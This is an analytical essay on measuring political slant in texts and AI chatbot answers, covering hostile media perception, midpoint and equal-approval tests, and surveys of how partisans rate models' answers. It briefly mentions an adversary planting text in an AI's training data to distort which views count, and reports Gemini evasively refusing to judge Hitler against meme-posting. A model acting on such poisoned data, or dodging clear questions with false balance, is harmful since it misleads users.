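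An "AI-written" label can make a balanced answer look slanted if it reassures one side more than the other. Suppose supporters and opponents of the gun law each see an unlabeled answer as slanted 1.5 points against their side, so their ratings of −1.5 and +1.5 average to zero. If the label lowers the opponents' rating to +1 and leaves the supporters' unchanged, the average becomes −0.25, and the same answer now seems to lean slightly against the law.

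## What can ratings from two opposed groups reveal about a text?

Any difference in how the two sides' perceptions shift can distort a text's average rating. For example, an "AI-written" label distorts the average when it reassures only one side. A simple model, which does not come from any of the studies, illustrates the size of the distortion.

Let *s* be the text's actual slant on the −5 to +5 scale, where 0 is balanced and positive numbers favor side B. In the gun-law example, B stands for the law's supporters and A for its opponents. Each group sees the text as less friendly to itself than it is, by *h*_A and *h*_B points:

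Group A's rating = s + h_A

Group B's rating = s − h_B

Subtracting the second rating from the first gives the gap between the groups, and averaging the two gives their midpoint:

Gap = h_A + h_B

Midpoint = s + (h_A − h_B) / 2

Suppose each group's rating is the text's slant plus a shift toward the opposing side. The gap between the two ratings then depends only on the readers' shifts. The midpoint of the ratings equals the slant only if the two shifts are the same size. A tester has two ratings but three unknowns, the slant and the two shifts, so different combinations of them fit the same ratings.

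Suppose opponents of the gun law rate an article at +2 and supporters rate it at −1. Several explanations fit these ratings exactly. The article may be balanced, with opponents' ratings shifted by 2 points and supporters' by 1. It may lean half a point toward the law, with both groups' ratings shifted by 1.5. Or it may lean a full point toward the law, with opponents' ratings shifted by 1 and supporters' by 2.

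If neither group sees the article as friendlier to its side than it is, the slant must still lie between the two ratings, here between −1 and +2. When both ratings fall on the same side of zero, the tester also learns the slant's direction. If even the law's supporters rate an editorial as favoring the law by one point, it favors the law by at least that much. But this helps mainly with openly slanted texts, and the inference fails if a group assimilates, as the participants in the wild rice experiment tended to do.

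### The Beirut ratings again

In the Beirut experiment, a rating of 5 meant fair and higher numbers favored Israel. The pro-Israeli group's average was 2.9 and the pro-Arab group's was 6.7, which gives a midpoint of 4.8. By the midpoint test, the programs were almost perfectly fair, but the neutral students' average of 3.8 would mean that they leaned against Israel by more than a point.

The partisans' ratings can't show which is right, because they fit both nearly equal shifts (2.1 and 1.7 points) and very unequal ones (0.9 and 2.9). Treating the midpoint as evidence that the programs were fair requires assuming that the two groups were about equally prone to see hostility.

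A tester who pooled all the partisans would get a different answer again, because 68 of them were pro-Israeli and only 27 were pro-Arab:

(68 × 2.9 + 27 × 6.7) / 95 ≈ 3.98

The pooled average is close to the neutral students' rating, but only because of how many students each side had. If 27 pro-Israeli and 68 pro-Arab students had given the same average ratings, the pooled average would have been about 5.62, and the same programs would have seemed to favor Israel. Giving each side equal weight removes the effect of group size, but it doesn't correct for one side's ratings shifting further than the other's.

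### Why more ratings don't help

Recruiting more people makes each group's average more precise. In the study of the UPS strike, ratings within each group had a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. At that spread, the midpoint between the two averages would have a standard error of about 0.11 points with 100 raters on each side and about 0.01 with 10,000. But if one group's ratings are shifted 2 points from the true slant and the other's are shifted 1 point in the opposite direction, the midpoint will be off by about half a point however many people are recruited.

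Political scientists face the same problem when they ask voters to place parties on a left–right scale. Swatton (2023), in *Collected Notes on Aldrich-Mckelevey Scaling*, draws on research about combining forecasts to explain that averaging reduces noise but does not necessarily remove a bias that the raters share. Forecasters later find out whether an event happened, but nobody ever observes a party's true position or a text's true slant.

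Adding a third group of raters doesn't help either, because it adds an unknown shift along with the new rating. Adding more texts looks more promising. If two groups each rate two articles, the tester has four ratings and four unknowns (two slants and two shifts), which seems to be enough.

But different combinations of slants and shifts can still produce the same ratings. Suppose opponents of the gun law rate the first article at +2 and the second at +3, while supporters rate them at −1 and 0. The slants could be 0 and 1, with shifts of 2 for opponents and 1 for supporters, or 0.5 and 1.5, with shifts of 1.5 for each group. Adding the same amount to both slants and to *h*_B, and subtracting it from *h*_A, leaves every rating unchanged. The tester learns that the second article is one point more favorable to the law than the first, but not which of them, if either, is balanced.

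The method that Swatton examines, which Aldrich and McKelvey introduced in 1977, has the same limit. It gives each respondent a personal shift and stretch, because some people spread their ratings widely and others keep them close together. Swatton shows that the model has no unique solution with fewer than three rated items. Software may still return positions for two items, but they are meaningless. With three or more, the method can estimate the items' relative positions, but the researcher sets the zero by convention, for example by making the average position 0. A set of articles that all lean the same way would then appear balanced on average.

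### From perceived slant to approval

Asking for approval instead of slant does not remove the problem. Suppose that everyone gives a text 100 points if it seems balanced and takes off 10 for each point of perceived slant in either direction. The table shows the results when *h*_A is 2 and *h*_B is 1:

| Actual slant | A's perceived slant | B's perceived slant | A's approval | B's approval | Total |
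|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −1 | −4 | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| −2 | 0 | −3 | 100 | 70 | 170 |
| −0.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 | 85 | 85 | 170 |
| 0 | +2 | −1 | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| +1 | +3 | 0 | 70 | 100 | 170 |
| +2 | +4 | +1 | 60 | 90 | 150 |

The groups approve equally when they see slants of the same size in opposite directions. Setting s + h_A equal to −(s − h_B) gives:

s = (h_B − h_A) / 2

With these shifts, the winning text has a slant of −0.5, half a point toward A, the side that is quicker to see hostility. It is also the text whose two slant ratings have a midpoint of zero, so in this model equal approval and the midpoint test select the same text, with the same error.

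Under this formula, each side also has a reason to become more suspicious, because every extra point of perceptual shift moves the equal-approval text half a point in that side's favor. If a campaign of accusations raised *h*_A from 2 to 4, the equal-approval text would move from −0.5 to −1.5, even though the evidence and arguments had not changed.

Total approval can't identify the balanced text either. It stays at 170 for every slant from −2 to +1, because one side's approval rises by as much as the other's falls. In general, the total is constant between −*h*_A and *h*_B and falls outside that range. No change to the slant of a text within the range can raise one side's approval without lowering the other's, so all these texts lie on what Stray and colleagues call the Pareto frontier. They prove that under mild assumptions, the frontier contains exactly one point of equal approval. This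 is also true in the model, but being the only text there with equal approval does not make it balanced.

The combined ratings in Stray and colleagues' own data seem to vary more than this. On a scale from 0 to 1, answers arguing the conservative side averaged 0.74 among people on the conservative side of an issue and 0.48 among those on the liberal side, for a total of 1.22. Answers arguing the liberal side averaged 0.47 and 0.75 respectively, also totaling 1.22. Answers with a paragraph for each side averaged 0.68 and 0.69, totaling 1.37.

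The one-sided answers may have been slanted enough to fall outside the flat range. People may also have liked the two-sided answers for other reasons, such as learning something from them. Or approval may drop faster as a text seems more slanted, so that a second point of perceived slant lowers approval more than the first. Total approval then has a peak. If the loss grows with the square of the perceived slant, for example, the peak is at (h_B − h_A)/2, which is the equal-approval text. A higher total is therefore good evidence that an answer is more widely acceptable than a one-sided answer, but not that its slant is zero.

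### Two ways to go wrong

A test based on two opposed groups' ratings can fail a balanced text or pass a slanted one. Suppose positive ratings mean a slant toward B, and hostile media perception shifts group A's ratings by +2 and group B's by −1. The midpoint of the two groups' ratings for a balanced article is then +0.5. If the tester accepts only midpoints within 0.25 of zero, the balanced article fails, and the only articles that pass are those slanted toward A, with a true slant between −0.75 and −0.25.

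A looser test reduces the first error but increases the second. If the tester accepts midpoints within 0.5 of zero, the balanced article just passes, but so does one that leans one point toward A. An article that leans only a quarter of a point toward B still fails. The tester could correct for this by moving the target to +0.5, but only if she knew the difference between the two shifts.

Other tests require that neither group see much of a lean, which may be impossible for any article. The two groups' ratings differ by 3 points whatever the article contains, so no article can bring both ratings within one point of zero. A developer who kept revising an answer to pass such a test would never succeed, and might conclude that the subject could not be covered neutrally.

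When the two groups' shifts are equal, neither the midpoint test nor the equal-approval test favors a side, however large the shifts are. A weak effect can therefore bias the result more than a strong one. Shifts of 3 and 3 leave the midpoint correct, while shifts of 1 and 0 move it by half a point. The meta-analyses estimate the average gap between opposed groups, but not how much each group contributes to it.

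### Complaints from both sides

Journalists have long used a rougher version of this test, the maxim that a report is fair if both sides complain about it. The Jewish Chronicle's opinion piece *Is the BBC biased when it comes to Israel* suggested that almost equal complaints from the two sides surely made the BBC "more balanced than biased," but concluded that the question was still open.

In PressThink's *We Have No Idea Who's Right* (2011), the press critic Jay Rosen objected to a report by the American broadcaster NPR on new rules for abortion clinics in Kansas. The report said that abortion providers saw the rules as an attempt to close clinics and that opponents of abortion saw them as common sense, but it did not assess either view. NPR's ombudsman, Edward Schumacher-Matos, defended the report and added that Rosen's criticism showed that "NPR's reporting comes under attack from both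 the right and the left."

Rosen read this as an argument that NPR must be in the middle, and called it lame. He had criticized NPR for not trying to find out who was right, for example by comparing the rules with those for other procedures at Kansas clinics. He had not accused the report of leaning either way. Bruce Drake, a former head of news at NPR, called citing attacks from both sides "the lowest form of justification or defense."

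In the model, opponents of the gun law complain if they rate an article above zero, and supporters complain if they rate it below zero. Both sides therefore complain whenever the slant is between −*h*_A and *h*_B, the same range in which total approval is flat. With shifts of 2 and 1, that range runs from two points in A's favor to one point in B's. Complaints from both sides show only that an article's slant is somewhere in this range.

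Bernal, in *Impartiality and the BBC*, calls it a logical fallacy to infer that coverage is balanced because both sides criticize it. Balanced coverage may well attract criticism from both sides, but so may biased coverage, with one side criticizing it fairly and the other unfairly. Bernal adds that people who know the coverage favors them may complain anyway, to keep the advantage and offset their opponents' complaints.

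Tofel, in *Some Modest Concerns of a Loyal New York Times Reader*, objects that committed partisans will complain whatever a newspaper publishes. If so, their complaints contain almost no information. Suppose that both sides complain about 95% of balanced reports on a bitter conflict and 85% of slanted ones. An editor who thought a report equally likely to be balanced or slanted, and then heard from both sides, should raise the chance that it was balanced only from 50% to about 53%:

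0.95 / (0.95 + 0.85) ≈ 0.53

Equal numbers of complaints from two opposed groups reveal little about a text. If an outlet has 80,000 readers on one side and 20,000 on the other, it will receive 80 complaints from each side when one in 1,000 of the larger group and four in 1,000 of the smaller group complain, even though readers in the smaller group are four times as likely to complain. Some complainers haven't read the article, so the totals also depend on how well each side organizes.

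Sulzberger (2024), the publisher of the *New York Times*, gave a more careful account of such complaints in *Full text of A. G. Sulzberger's 2024 Reuters Memorial Lecture*. He recalled watching a crowd protest the paper's supposed anti-Palestinian bias below a billboard denouncing its supposed anti-Israel bias, and said that the two accusations were "almost always equal in volume and intensity." He did not believe that anger on all sides proved a news organization was doing something right, or that it was doing something wrong. Under the model, he is correct on both points, because balanced and moderately slanted reports can all draw complaints from both sides.

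### What the model leaves out

The model gives each group a single shift, but the experiments on bylines and audience size show that a group's shift can change with the conditions. It can probably change with the content too. Stray and colleagues expect that as an answer's arguments for one side get stronger, the other side will see the answer as less fair. An article with two strong cases and an article with two weak ones might both have a slant of 0 and still produce different shifts. Even if a tester had measured *h*_A and *h*_B on one article, they could not safely subtract those values from the ratings of another.

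Group averages also hide differences between members. Group B's average rating of an article is −1 if everyone rates it −1, or if half rate it 0 and half rate it −2. If people approve of anything they rate within one point of balance, everyone approves in the first case but only half do in the second. The average also depends on who signs up. In the Beirut experiment, students who said they knew more about the conflict saw more hostility, so recruiting experts on one side and casual supporters on the other could make the shifts unequal even if the two sides were otherwise alike.

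Two readers who see the same slight lean may also use the scale differently, with one rating it −1 and the other −2. *Estimating Individuals' Political Perceptions While Adjusting for Differential Item Functioning* tried to separate such habits from real differences in perception, using Americans' ratings of politicians and parties. It found that differences in scale use did not explain most of the variation. This gives some reason to think *h* reflects more than a habit of choosing high or low numbers, though rating a well-known politician is a different task from rating an unfamiliar article.

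Many disputes have more than two sides, as Sulzberger pointed out. A person who wants to leave gun laws to local governments may dislike an article for ignoring that option, but a scale from support for a national law to opposition can't represent her objection. Stray and colleagues say their definition extends to more than two groups, but acknowledge that people may disagree about which groups count as sides. They suggest a method that would guarantee representation to any sufficiently large group with similar views. Adding or removing a group can change which text wins.

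The model also assumes that everyone agrees on what a slant of zero means. British broadcasting rules, for example, require "due impartiality," which, according to the passage Bernal quotes, does not mean giving every view equal time. The regulator Ofcom rebuked the BBC because a presenter did not challenge the politician Lord Lawson enough in a 2017 radio interview on climate change.

Disagreement over whether balance means equal treatment or following the evidence has the same effect on the numbers as unequal shifts. Suppose one tester puts an article at 0 because it gives both sides equal space, and another puts it at −1 because the evidence favors the gun law. If opponents of the law rate the article +2 and supporters rate it −1, the first tester calculates shifts of 2 for the opponents and 1 for the supporters. The second calculates shifts of 3 and 0, and concludes that the supporters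 read the article accurately and the opponents caused the whole gap.

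## What do slant ratings of AI answers show?

In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, researchers at Dartmouth College and Stanford University, released one of the two largest studies of how the public rates AI answers on politics. Democrats and Republicans mostly agreed about which way the answers leaned. Both usually saw a slant toward Democrats, and Republicans thought it was stronger. If hostile media perception had taken its absolute form, Democrats would have seen a Republican slant in the same answers that Republicans thought favored Democrats.

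### How comparisons become a score

The researchers gave 30 political questions to 24 language models from eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and xAI. They then removed the models' names and had people compare the answers in pairs, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*. 10,007 Americans made 180,126 judgments, an average of 18 each. Grimmer explained in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* that participants said which of two answers was more biased, or that both or neither were, and then which way the bias went.

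Comparing two answers removes some of the reader's influence, because a constant shift in perception affects both equally. The comparison doesn't show where either answer is relative to neutral, so the ranking of the models is more reliable than any model's distance from zero. Hall accepts part of this in *AI's Political Architecture*, writing that contested political issues have no ground truth but that researchers can compare how biased different answers are.

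The researchers score a model by averaging people's judgments, with negative numbers indicating a slant toward Democrats. Fox Business reported scores of −0.17 for OpenAI's o3 and −0.02 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. If each judgment of a Democratic slant counts as −1, no slant as 0 and a Republican slant as +1, a score of −0.17 would mean that the share of "Democratic" judgments was 17 percentage points higher than the share of "Republican" ones. The shares could be 17% and 0%, for example, or 45% and 28%.

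A score near zero is just as ambiguous. Gemini's −0.02 could mean that almost everyone found its answers neutral, or that Republicans and Democrats accused it of opposite biases about equally often. The second case would be hostile media perception, which an average can't show. Participants saw o3 as leaning toward Democrats on 27 topics and neither way on three. They saw Gemini as leaning toward Democrats on six, toward Republicans on three and neither way on 21. But people could also have disagreed within a topic, so the results need to be broken down by party.

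### What each party saw

Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all of the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. Both groups rated xAI's models as the second most left-leaning, even though Elon Musk had promised unbiased answers.

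On average, people's ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. This is hard to reconcile with Democrats seeing a slant in seven of the eight companies' models, since those seven must include at least one of the two. The count of seven probably includes slants too small to distinguish from zero, so it is better evidence that the parties agreed about OpenAI and xAI than that they agreed about every company.

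The agreement was weaker when the researchers repeated the exercise with major models released by late summer 2025. All except Gemini scored as noticeably left-leaning, and Grok scored furthest left. Republicans again saw more left-wing slant than Democrats and independents did. Democrats saw a left-wing slant in only three of the five models for which Hall shows results by party. For the other two, the parties may have disagreed about the direction of the slant, or Democrats may have seen none.

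The companies have since replaced all of these models, so the scores no longer describe the products people use, but they are still useful for judging the method. Westwood did not expect a model's rating to be permanent or universal. At a Hoover Institution meeting in March 2025, he called political neutrality in technology "a moving target" and showed that perceived slant varied with the user's ideology and the topic.

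### What agreement between the parties supports

In the relative form of hostile media perception, both sides agree on the direction of a slant but disagree on its degree. For example, an answer might have an actual slant of −2, where negative numbers favor Democrats. If each party sees the answer as one point more favorable to the other party than it is, Republicans rate it −3 and Democrats rate it −1.

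The Democrats' ratings are more informative than the Republicans'. Hostile media perception could explain why Republicans see a left-wing slant, but not why Democrats see a slant in their own favor. The Democrats' agreement is therefore good evidence that people were responding to something in the answers. Hiding the names strengthens this evidence, because participants could not have been reacting to their opinions of Musk or OpenAI.

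Participants may have been responding to what the answers said, as their ratings of three answers about the death penalty suggest. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote that the United States should abolish the death penalty because it gives people no second chance. It did not mention victims' families or the possibility that executions deter crime, and participants rated the answer as left-leaning. They rated a Gemini answer to the same question as neutral and one from Amazon's Nova as fairly right-leaning. If participants had simply assumed that every AI leans left, they would not have rated the three answers so differently.

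But the parties can agree about the direction and still share a mistaken idea of where the middle is. Suppose the answer is balanced, at 0, but both parties place the middle two points too far to the right. Without hostile perception, everyone would rate the answer at −2. If hostile perception also shifts each party's rating one point toward the other side, Republicans rate it at −3 and Democrats at −1. The left-leaning answer in the earlier example received the same ratings, so a tester can't tell the two cases apart from the ratings alone.

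Americans in both parties could share such a standard because they know the same political system. In many other English-speaking countries, even conservatives widely accept a large government role in health insurance. An answer that seems moderate there may look left-wing to American Democrats as well as Republicans. Both groups have read the answer correctly, but their agreement reflects what counts as moderate in the United States.

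Democrats may also recognize an answer as typical of their party without thinking it is unfair. A Democrat who opposes the death penalty may say that an answer supporting abolition leans Democratic only because she knows abolition is more popular among Democrats. A familiar tone or choice of words could have the same effect. The researchers asked about bias, which should discourage this interpretation, but participants may not have distinguished between a biased answer and one typical of their party.

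Democrats may also have assimilated the answers, reading them as closer to their own views than they were. Their ratings would then exaggerate the left-wing slant and would no longer be reluctant testimony. Assimilation seems more likely when a text doesn't appear to threaten the reader's side, and many Democrats may have seen these answers that way.

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall make a narrower claim that avoids most of these difficulties. They told Fox Business that whatever the reasons, "the models look left-slanted to users by default." Their data support this well for the questions they asked and the models they tested. The ratings can't establish the Fox Business headline's broader claim that AI bias leans left.

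### What happens when a model is told to be neutral

The researchers also instructed models to take a neutral stance and had people rate the new answers. Participants saw less slant in these answers, and this effect was particularly strong among Republicans, according to the Polarization Research Lab. Participants also considered the answers better, were more likely to trust them and were, on average, more willing to consider using the model. Among Republicans, this willingness rose modestly.

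This is stronger evidence than a comparison between companies that ratings depend on the text, because the researchers changed the answers themselves. A Google model's neutral answer on the death penalty acknowledged uncertainty, gave strong arguments for both sides and noted that states remain divided. Readers had good reason to find it less slanted than an answer that argued only for abolition.

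The neutral answers also used words such as "balance," "careful," "complex" and "sides" more often. Some readers may have taken these words as signs of fairness without checking whether the arguments were evenly matched. If so, a developer could improve a model's rating by adding cautious phrases to an answer that still gives one side the better case. To test this, researchers would need to vary the wording and the arguments separately.

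Republicans' ratings changed more than Democrats' when answers became less left-leaning. If each party's perceptual shift were fixed, both parties' ratings should have changed by the same amount. The difference may have arisen because many Democrats had already seen no slant and could not see any less. Or hedged language may reassure Republicans in particular, so that their shift shrinks as the text changes. Part of the improvement would then come from readers becoming less suspicious.

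The later round gives some evidence that people want neutral answers even when a slanted one would favor their side. Republicans rated Republican-slanted answers higher than other groups did, and Democrats did the same for Democratic-slanted ones. But Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers much higher in quality when evaluators had judged them unslanted. Hall takes this to mean that Americans don't want a chatbot that flatters their politics. He may be right, but people could also call an answer unslanted because they think it is good. If the same people gave both ratings, that would account for some of the link between quality and perceived neutrality.

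Grimmer said that language models could produce more neutral answers when instructed to, but could not assess bias as the human raters did. For that reason, Hall criticizes OpenAI and Anthropic for using their own models to score political bias. The models' scores may be repeatable, but they don't reliably measure the bias that the public perceives.

### How the questions and instructions affect the result

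Human ratings also depend on which answers the researchers collect. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, put the study's questions to six newer models for the *Washington Post*. A reporter, rather than a public sample, judged whether each answer contained a left-leaning argument, a right-leaning argument or both. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers. The figure was 43% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for Grok 4.3, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides 93% of the time.

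These results resemble the public's ratings of earlier models, with Gemini as the most balanced. They don't rely on partisans' reactions, so they give some independent support for the direction of slant that people perceived. But Schaul required answers of no more than 30 words, which left little room for a second argument.

A critic on the forum LessWrong repeated the test under other conditions, in *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*. The critic used AI models to score the answers, and their labels matched the *Post*'s own in 178 of 180 cases. The table shows the percentage of answers with only left-leaning arguments:

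| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The *Post*'s published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Without the 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the *Post*'s instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without "fringe" questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The critic counted a question as fringe unless at least 30% of Democrats favored the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favored the right-leaning one. One of the fringe questions asked whether the United States should conquer new territories for their resources. Most Republicans would also answer no, so a model that answers no is not siding with Democrats in a real dispute.

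The instructions also matter for the original study. Westwood and colleagues used the same ones as Schaul, except that they asked for longer answers. For example, the models had to write at a ninth-grade level and were told not to give "the essay" a title. The critic suspects that the word "essay" encouraged the models to argue for one side, although the results of tests of this explanation were within the margin of error. The public may therefore have accurately rated answers that were more one-sided than those people normally get. The ratings would then give a misleading picture of the product, but not because of hostile media perception.

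The lean persisted under fairer conditions. The critic had AI models judge each answer's overall position, including how it weighed the evidence. Even without the fringe questions, these judges placed 67.4% of GPT-5.5's answers at least slightly left of center, though they rated most of those as moderate. They judged 81.1% of Claude's answers evenhanded. The size of a model's lean therefore depends heavily on the test, but its direction is more consistent. Ratings of newer answers do not all agree with the *Post* about which models are balanced. Stray and colleagues, who asked about approval, found that Gemini's default answers leaned liberal.

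Giving each model a single score also assumes that everyone gets much the same answer. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 Americans asked ChatGPT the same election questions with its memory of earlier conversations on and off, in the days before the midterm elections. With memory on, the answers moved toward the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. The change is small and the results are preliminary, but a Democrat and a Republican who disagree about the slant of ChatGPT's answers at home may be reading slightly different texts. In Westwood and colleagues' study, however, both parties rated answers from the same pool, so personalization can't explain the gap between their ratings.

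### Slant and accuracy

People may also rate an answer as slanted because it contains a fact they dislike. For example, supporters of a failed policy may call an answer biased because it correctly describes the failure. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall don't think this explains their results. They argue that their topics mostly involve trade-offs between values that facts can't resolve. They add that Democrats, Republicans and independents all saw slant on many topics, which would be surprising if one party were just rejecting unwelcome information.

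The second reason is more convincing, because Democrats have little motive to call a fact biased when it helps them. The first applies better to some topics than to others. People can agree about how the death penalty operates and still disagree about whether it is just. But the study also covered tariffs, and an answer about tariffs usually covers their effects on prices and jobs. If the best evidence suggests that tariffs do harm, an accurate answer may sound like criticism of a party that supports them. Both parties might then agree that the answer leans left, even though its economics are correct.

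Hall acknowledged to Harrison that users may see an incorrect answer as neutral or a correct one as slanted. He thinks some matters of fact or principle may have to outweigh perceptions of slant, and he described neutrality as "not a panacea." A neutral stance can also favor the status quo, which is itself a political position.

Hall gives an example of what can go wrong when a model avoids taking sides. In February 2024, a user asked Gemini whether Hitler or Elon Musk's tweeting of memes had harmed society more, and it replied that both were bad and that people should decide for themselves. Google quickly fixed the problem. Hall therefore wants developers to test factual accuracy separately from slant, and to check whether a model can distinguish a question of evidence from a question of values. He and his colleagues also planned to collect slant ratings on subjects where the facts are clear.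 He said people might hear bias in the tone of a model that says it is only giving them facts.

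## Can an AI answer win equal approval from both sides?

People on opposite sides of a dispute can approve of the same AI answer about equally, at least in a survey. In the study by Stray and colleagues, answers that gave each side a paragraph got almost the same average approval from both sides across 20 divisive issues. If hostile media perception had been strong, both groups should have rated these answers lower because they saw them as biased against their own side.

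### How maximum equal approval works

The definition starts with a prompt, *x*, and a possible answer, *y*. Each group has an approval score for that answer, written s₁(x, y) and s₂(x, y). (Here *s* no longer stands for slant, as it did in the earlier model.) A score can be the percentage of a group who approve or, as in this study, the group's average rating. "Strongly disagree" counts as 0, "disagree" as 0.25, "neither" as 0.5, "agree" as 0.75 and "strongly agree" as 1. If four supporters of the gun law respond to "I approve of this AI response" with "strongly agree," "agree," "agree" and "disagree," their score is 2.75 / 4, or about 0.69.

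Suppose that six answers to a question about the law get these invented scores:

| Answer | Supporters (s₁) | Opponents (s₂) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for the law | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| Covers both sides, with a better case for the law | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Covers both sides, with equally good cases | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| Argues against the law | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Covers both sides in confusing prose | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |
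| Refuses to discuss the subject | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |

The first four answers are on the Pareto frontier, because no other answer would raise one group's approval without lowering the other's. The confusing answer and the refusal are not on it, because both groups prefer the answer that makes equally good cases for both sides.

The maximum equal approval answer, *y*\*, is the one on the frontier whose scores are closest together:

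y\* = the answer *y* on the frontier with the smallest |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|

In this example, that is the answer that makes an equally good case for each side. The refusal has a smaller approval gap between the two sides, but it is not on the frontier, so a chatbot can't qualify as neutral by displeasing everyone equally.

Stray and colleagues consider two other ways of choosing from the frontier. One compares the ratio of the scores, and the other picks the answer with the highest approval from its less satisfied group. All three methods pick the same answer if one on the frontier has equal scores, but they can pick different answers when a researcher has tested only a few. For example, an answer with scores of 0.70 and 0.61 has a smaller gap than one with scores of 0.62 and 0.80, but the second has slightly higher approval from its less satisfied group.

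The argument that exactly one such answer exists has two parts. First, a writer can change a text in countless small ways, each of which shifts approval slightly, so the frontier should have no gaps. If supporters approve more at one end and opponents approve more at the other, the scores must be equal somewhere in between. Second, the scores can't be equal at two points, because an answer scoring 0.60 with both groups isn't on the frontier if another scores 0.65 with both.

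This argument needs a slightly stronger assumption than the one Stray and colleagues state, which is that each group approves of some answer more than the other group does. Those answers must also be on the frontier. Suppose opponents of the gun law distrust AI so much that no answer scores above 0.50 with them, and the one they like best scores 0.60 with supporters. A poor answer might still score 0.30 with opponents and 0.20 with supporters, which meets the stated condition. But every answer on the frontier would be more popular with supporters than with opponents. The formula would then select the answer that scores 0.50 with opponents and 0.60 with supporters, because its approval is the most nearly equal on the frontier.

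The definition doesn't require high approval. Stray (2025), in the research proposal *Politically Neutral AI*, counted this as an advantage because the definition still works when hostile media perception leaves no answer that most people on both sides will accept. If the best available answer scored 0.30 with each group, it would still be the neutral one.

Someone also has to decide which groups count. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), testers can probably consider only a few groups at a time, perhaps three to five. Widely held views should count, but an adversary could exploit this by trying to make a fringe view seem more popular than it is, for example by planting text in the AI's training data.

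### How the study worked

Stray and colleagues released their data under the name PARETO. They chose issues that mainly involve values, such as whether to tax carbon emissions, and left out purely factual disputes, such as whether the climate is changing. Stray's earlier proposal also included factual questions with well-established answers and a check on whether the AI's answers changed people's opinions.

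For each issue, the researchers used one survey question to sort participants into sides. On guns, participants had to choose between stricter gun control and protecting broad Second Amendment rights.

Almost all of the 200 prompts were lightly edited Reddit posts. Each issue had ten prompts, ranging from neutral questions to strongly charged ones on either side. One was "Why isn't affirmative action racist?" The researchers couldn't find a neutral question about school vouchers, so they wrote one.

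They collected eight answers to each prompt, 1,600 in total, each limited to about 150 words. Five were the default answers of models available in early 2026: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT-5.4 also wrote an argument for each side and a balanced answer.

To make the balanced answer, GPT-5.4 shortened each one-sided argument to a paragraph and added an opening and a closing that took no side. The researchers had it try again if one side's paragraph took up more lines than the other's, and they put each side first for half of the prompts. This ensured equal space but not equally strong arguments, so equal approval was not guaranteed.

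The 7,434 participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The researchers aimed for 45% conservatives, 15% moderates and 40% liberals, and had to raise the payment from $2.25 to $3.00 to find enough conservatives. On each of four issues, participants stated their position, read one answer, rated their agreement with seven statements and wrote a comment. This produced 208,152 ratings. Participants knew an AI had written the answers, but not which model.

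Only about 19 people read each answer, too few to judge it reliably. The researchers therefore averaged the ten answers of each type on each issue, for about 186 readers per average. The definition applies to a single answer, though, and an average can look balanced even if five of the answers please mostly conservatives and the other five please mostly liberals.

### Which answers did best

The table shows the average approval scores and, out of 20 issues, how often each type of answer was on the frontier and how often it was the best equal-approval answer. The average gap is the size of the difference in approval, regardless of which side approved more. It comes from the researchers' figures for the less satisfied side and is approximate because of rounding.

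| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Average gap | On the frontier | Best equal-approval answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced (GPT-5.4) | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 17 | 12 |
| Claude default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 13 | 2 |
| Gemini default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.09 | 7 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 15 | 3 |
| Llama default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 10 | 0 |
| Grok default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.09 | 1 | 0 |
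| Conservative argument (GPT-5.4) | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 17 | 0 |
| Liberal argument (GPT-5.4) | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 14 | 0 |

The balanced answer was the best equal-approval answer on 12 of the 20 issues, whichever of the three methods the researchers used to choose from the frontier. Its average gap was 0.03, about what sampling error alone would produce if ratings within each side had a standard deviation of 0.25 and the 186 readers were evenly split. The study therefore gives no clear sign that either side was generally less happy with the balanced answers, though it could have missed small differences on particular issues.

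Overall scores can hide gaps on individual issues. Grok's overall scores from liberals and conservatives were almost identical, but on a typical issue its gap was as large as Gemini's. Its answers scored higher with liberals on abortion and universal basic income and higher with conservatives on deportation and taxing the wealthy, and these differences nearly canceled out. Both sides also gave it fairly low scores, which kept it off the frontier on every issue but one.

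The other four default answers scored higher with liberals on average, and GPT-5.4's had the most noticeable gap. On school vouchers and constitutional protection for hate speech, however, most of the default answers scored higher with conservatives. These were also two of the easiest issues to agree on, and the best answers scored about 0.70 with both sides. Abortion and healthcare were harder, although every issue had at least one answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides.

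A score of 0.68 falls just short of an average response of "agree." Even people reading an argument for their own side averaged about 0.75, so a balanced answer had little room to score higher. The balanced answer came from one company's model following detailed instructions, so its success shows that an AI can win this level of approval, but not that chatbots were doing so by default.

### Where the balanced answer lost approval

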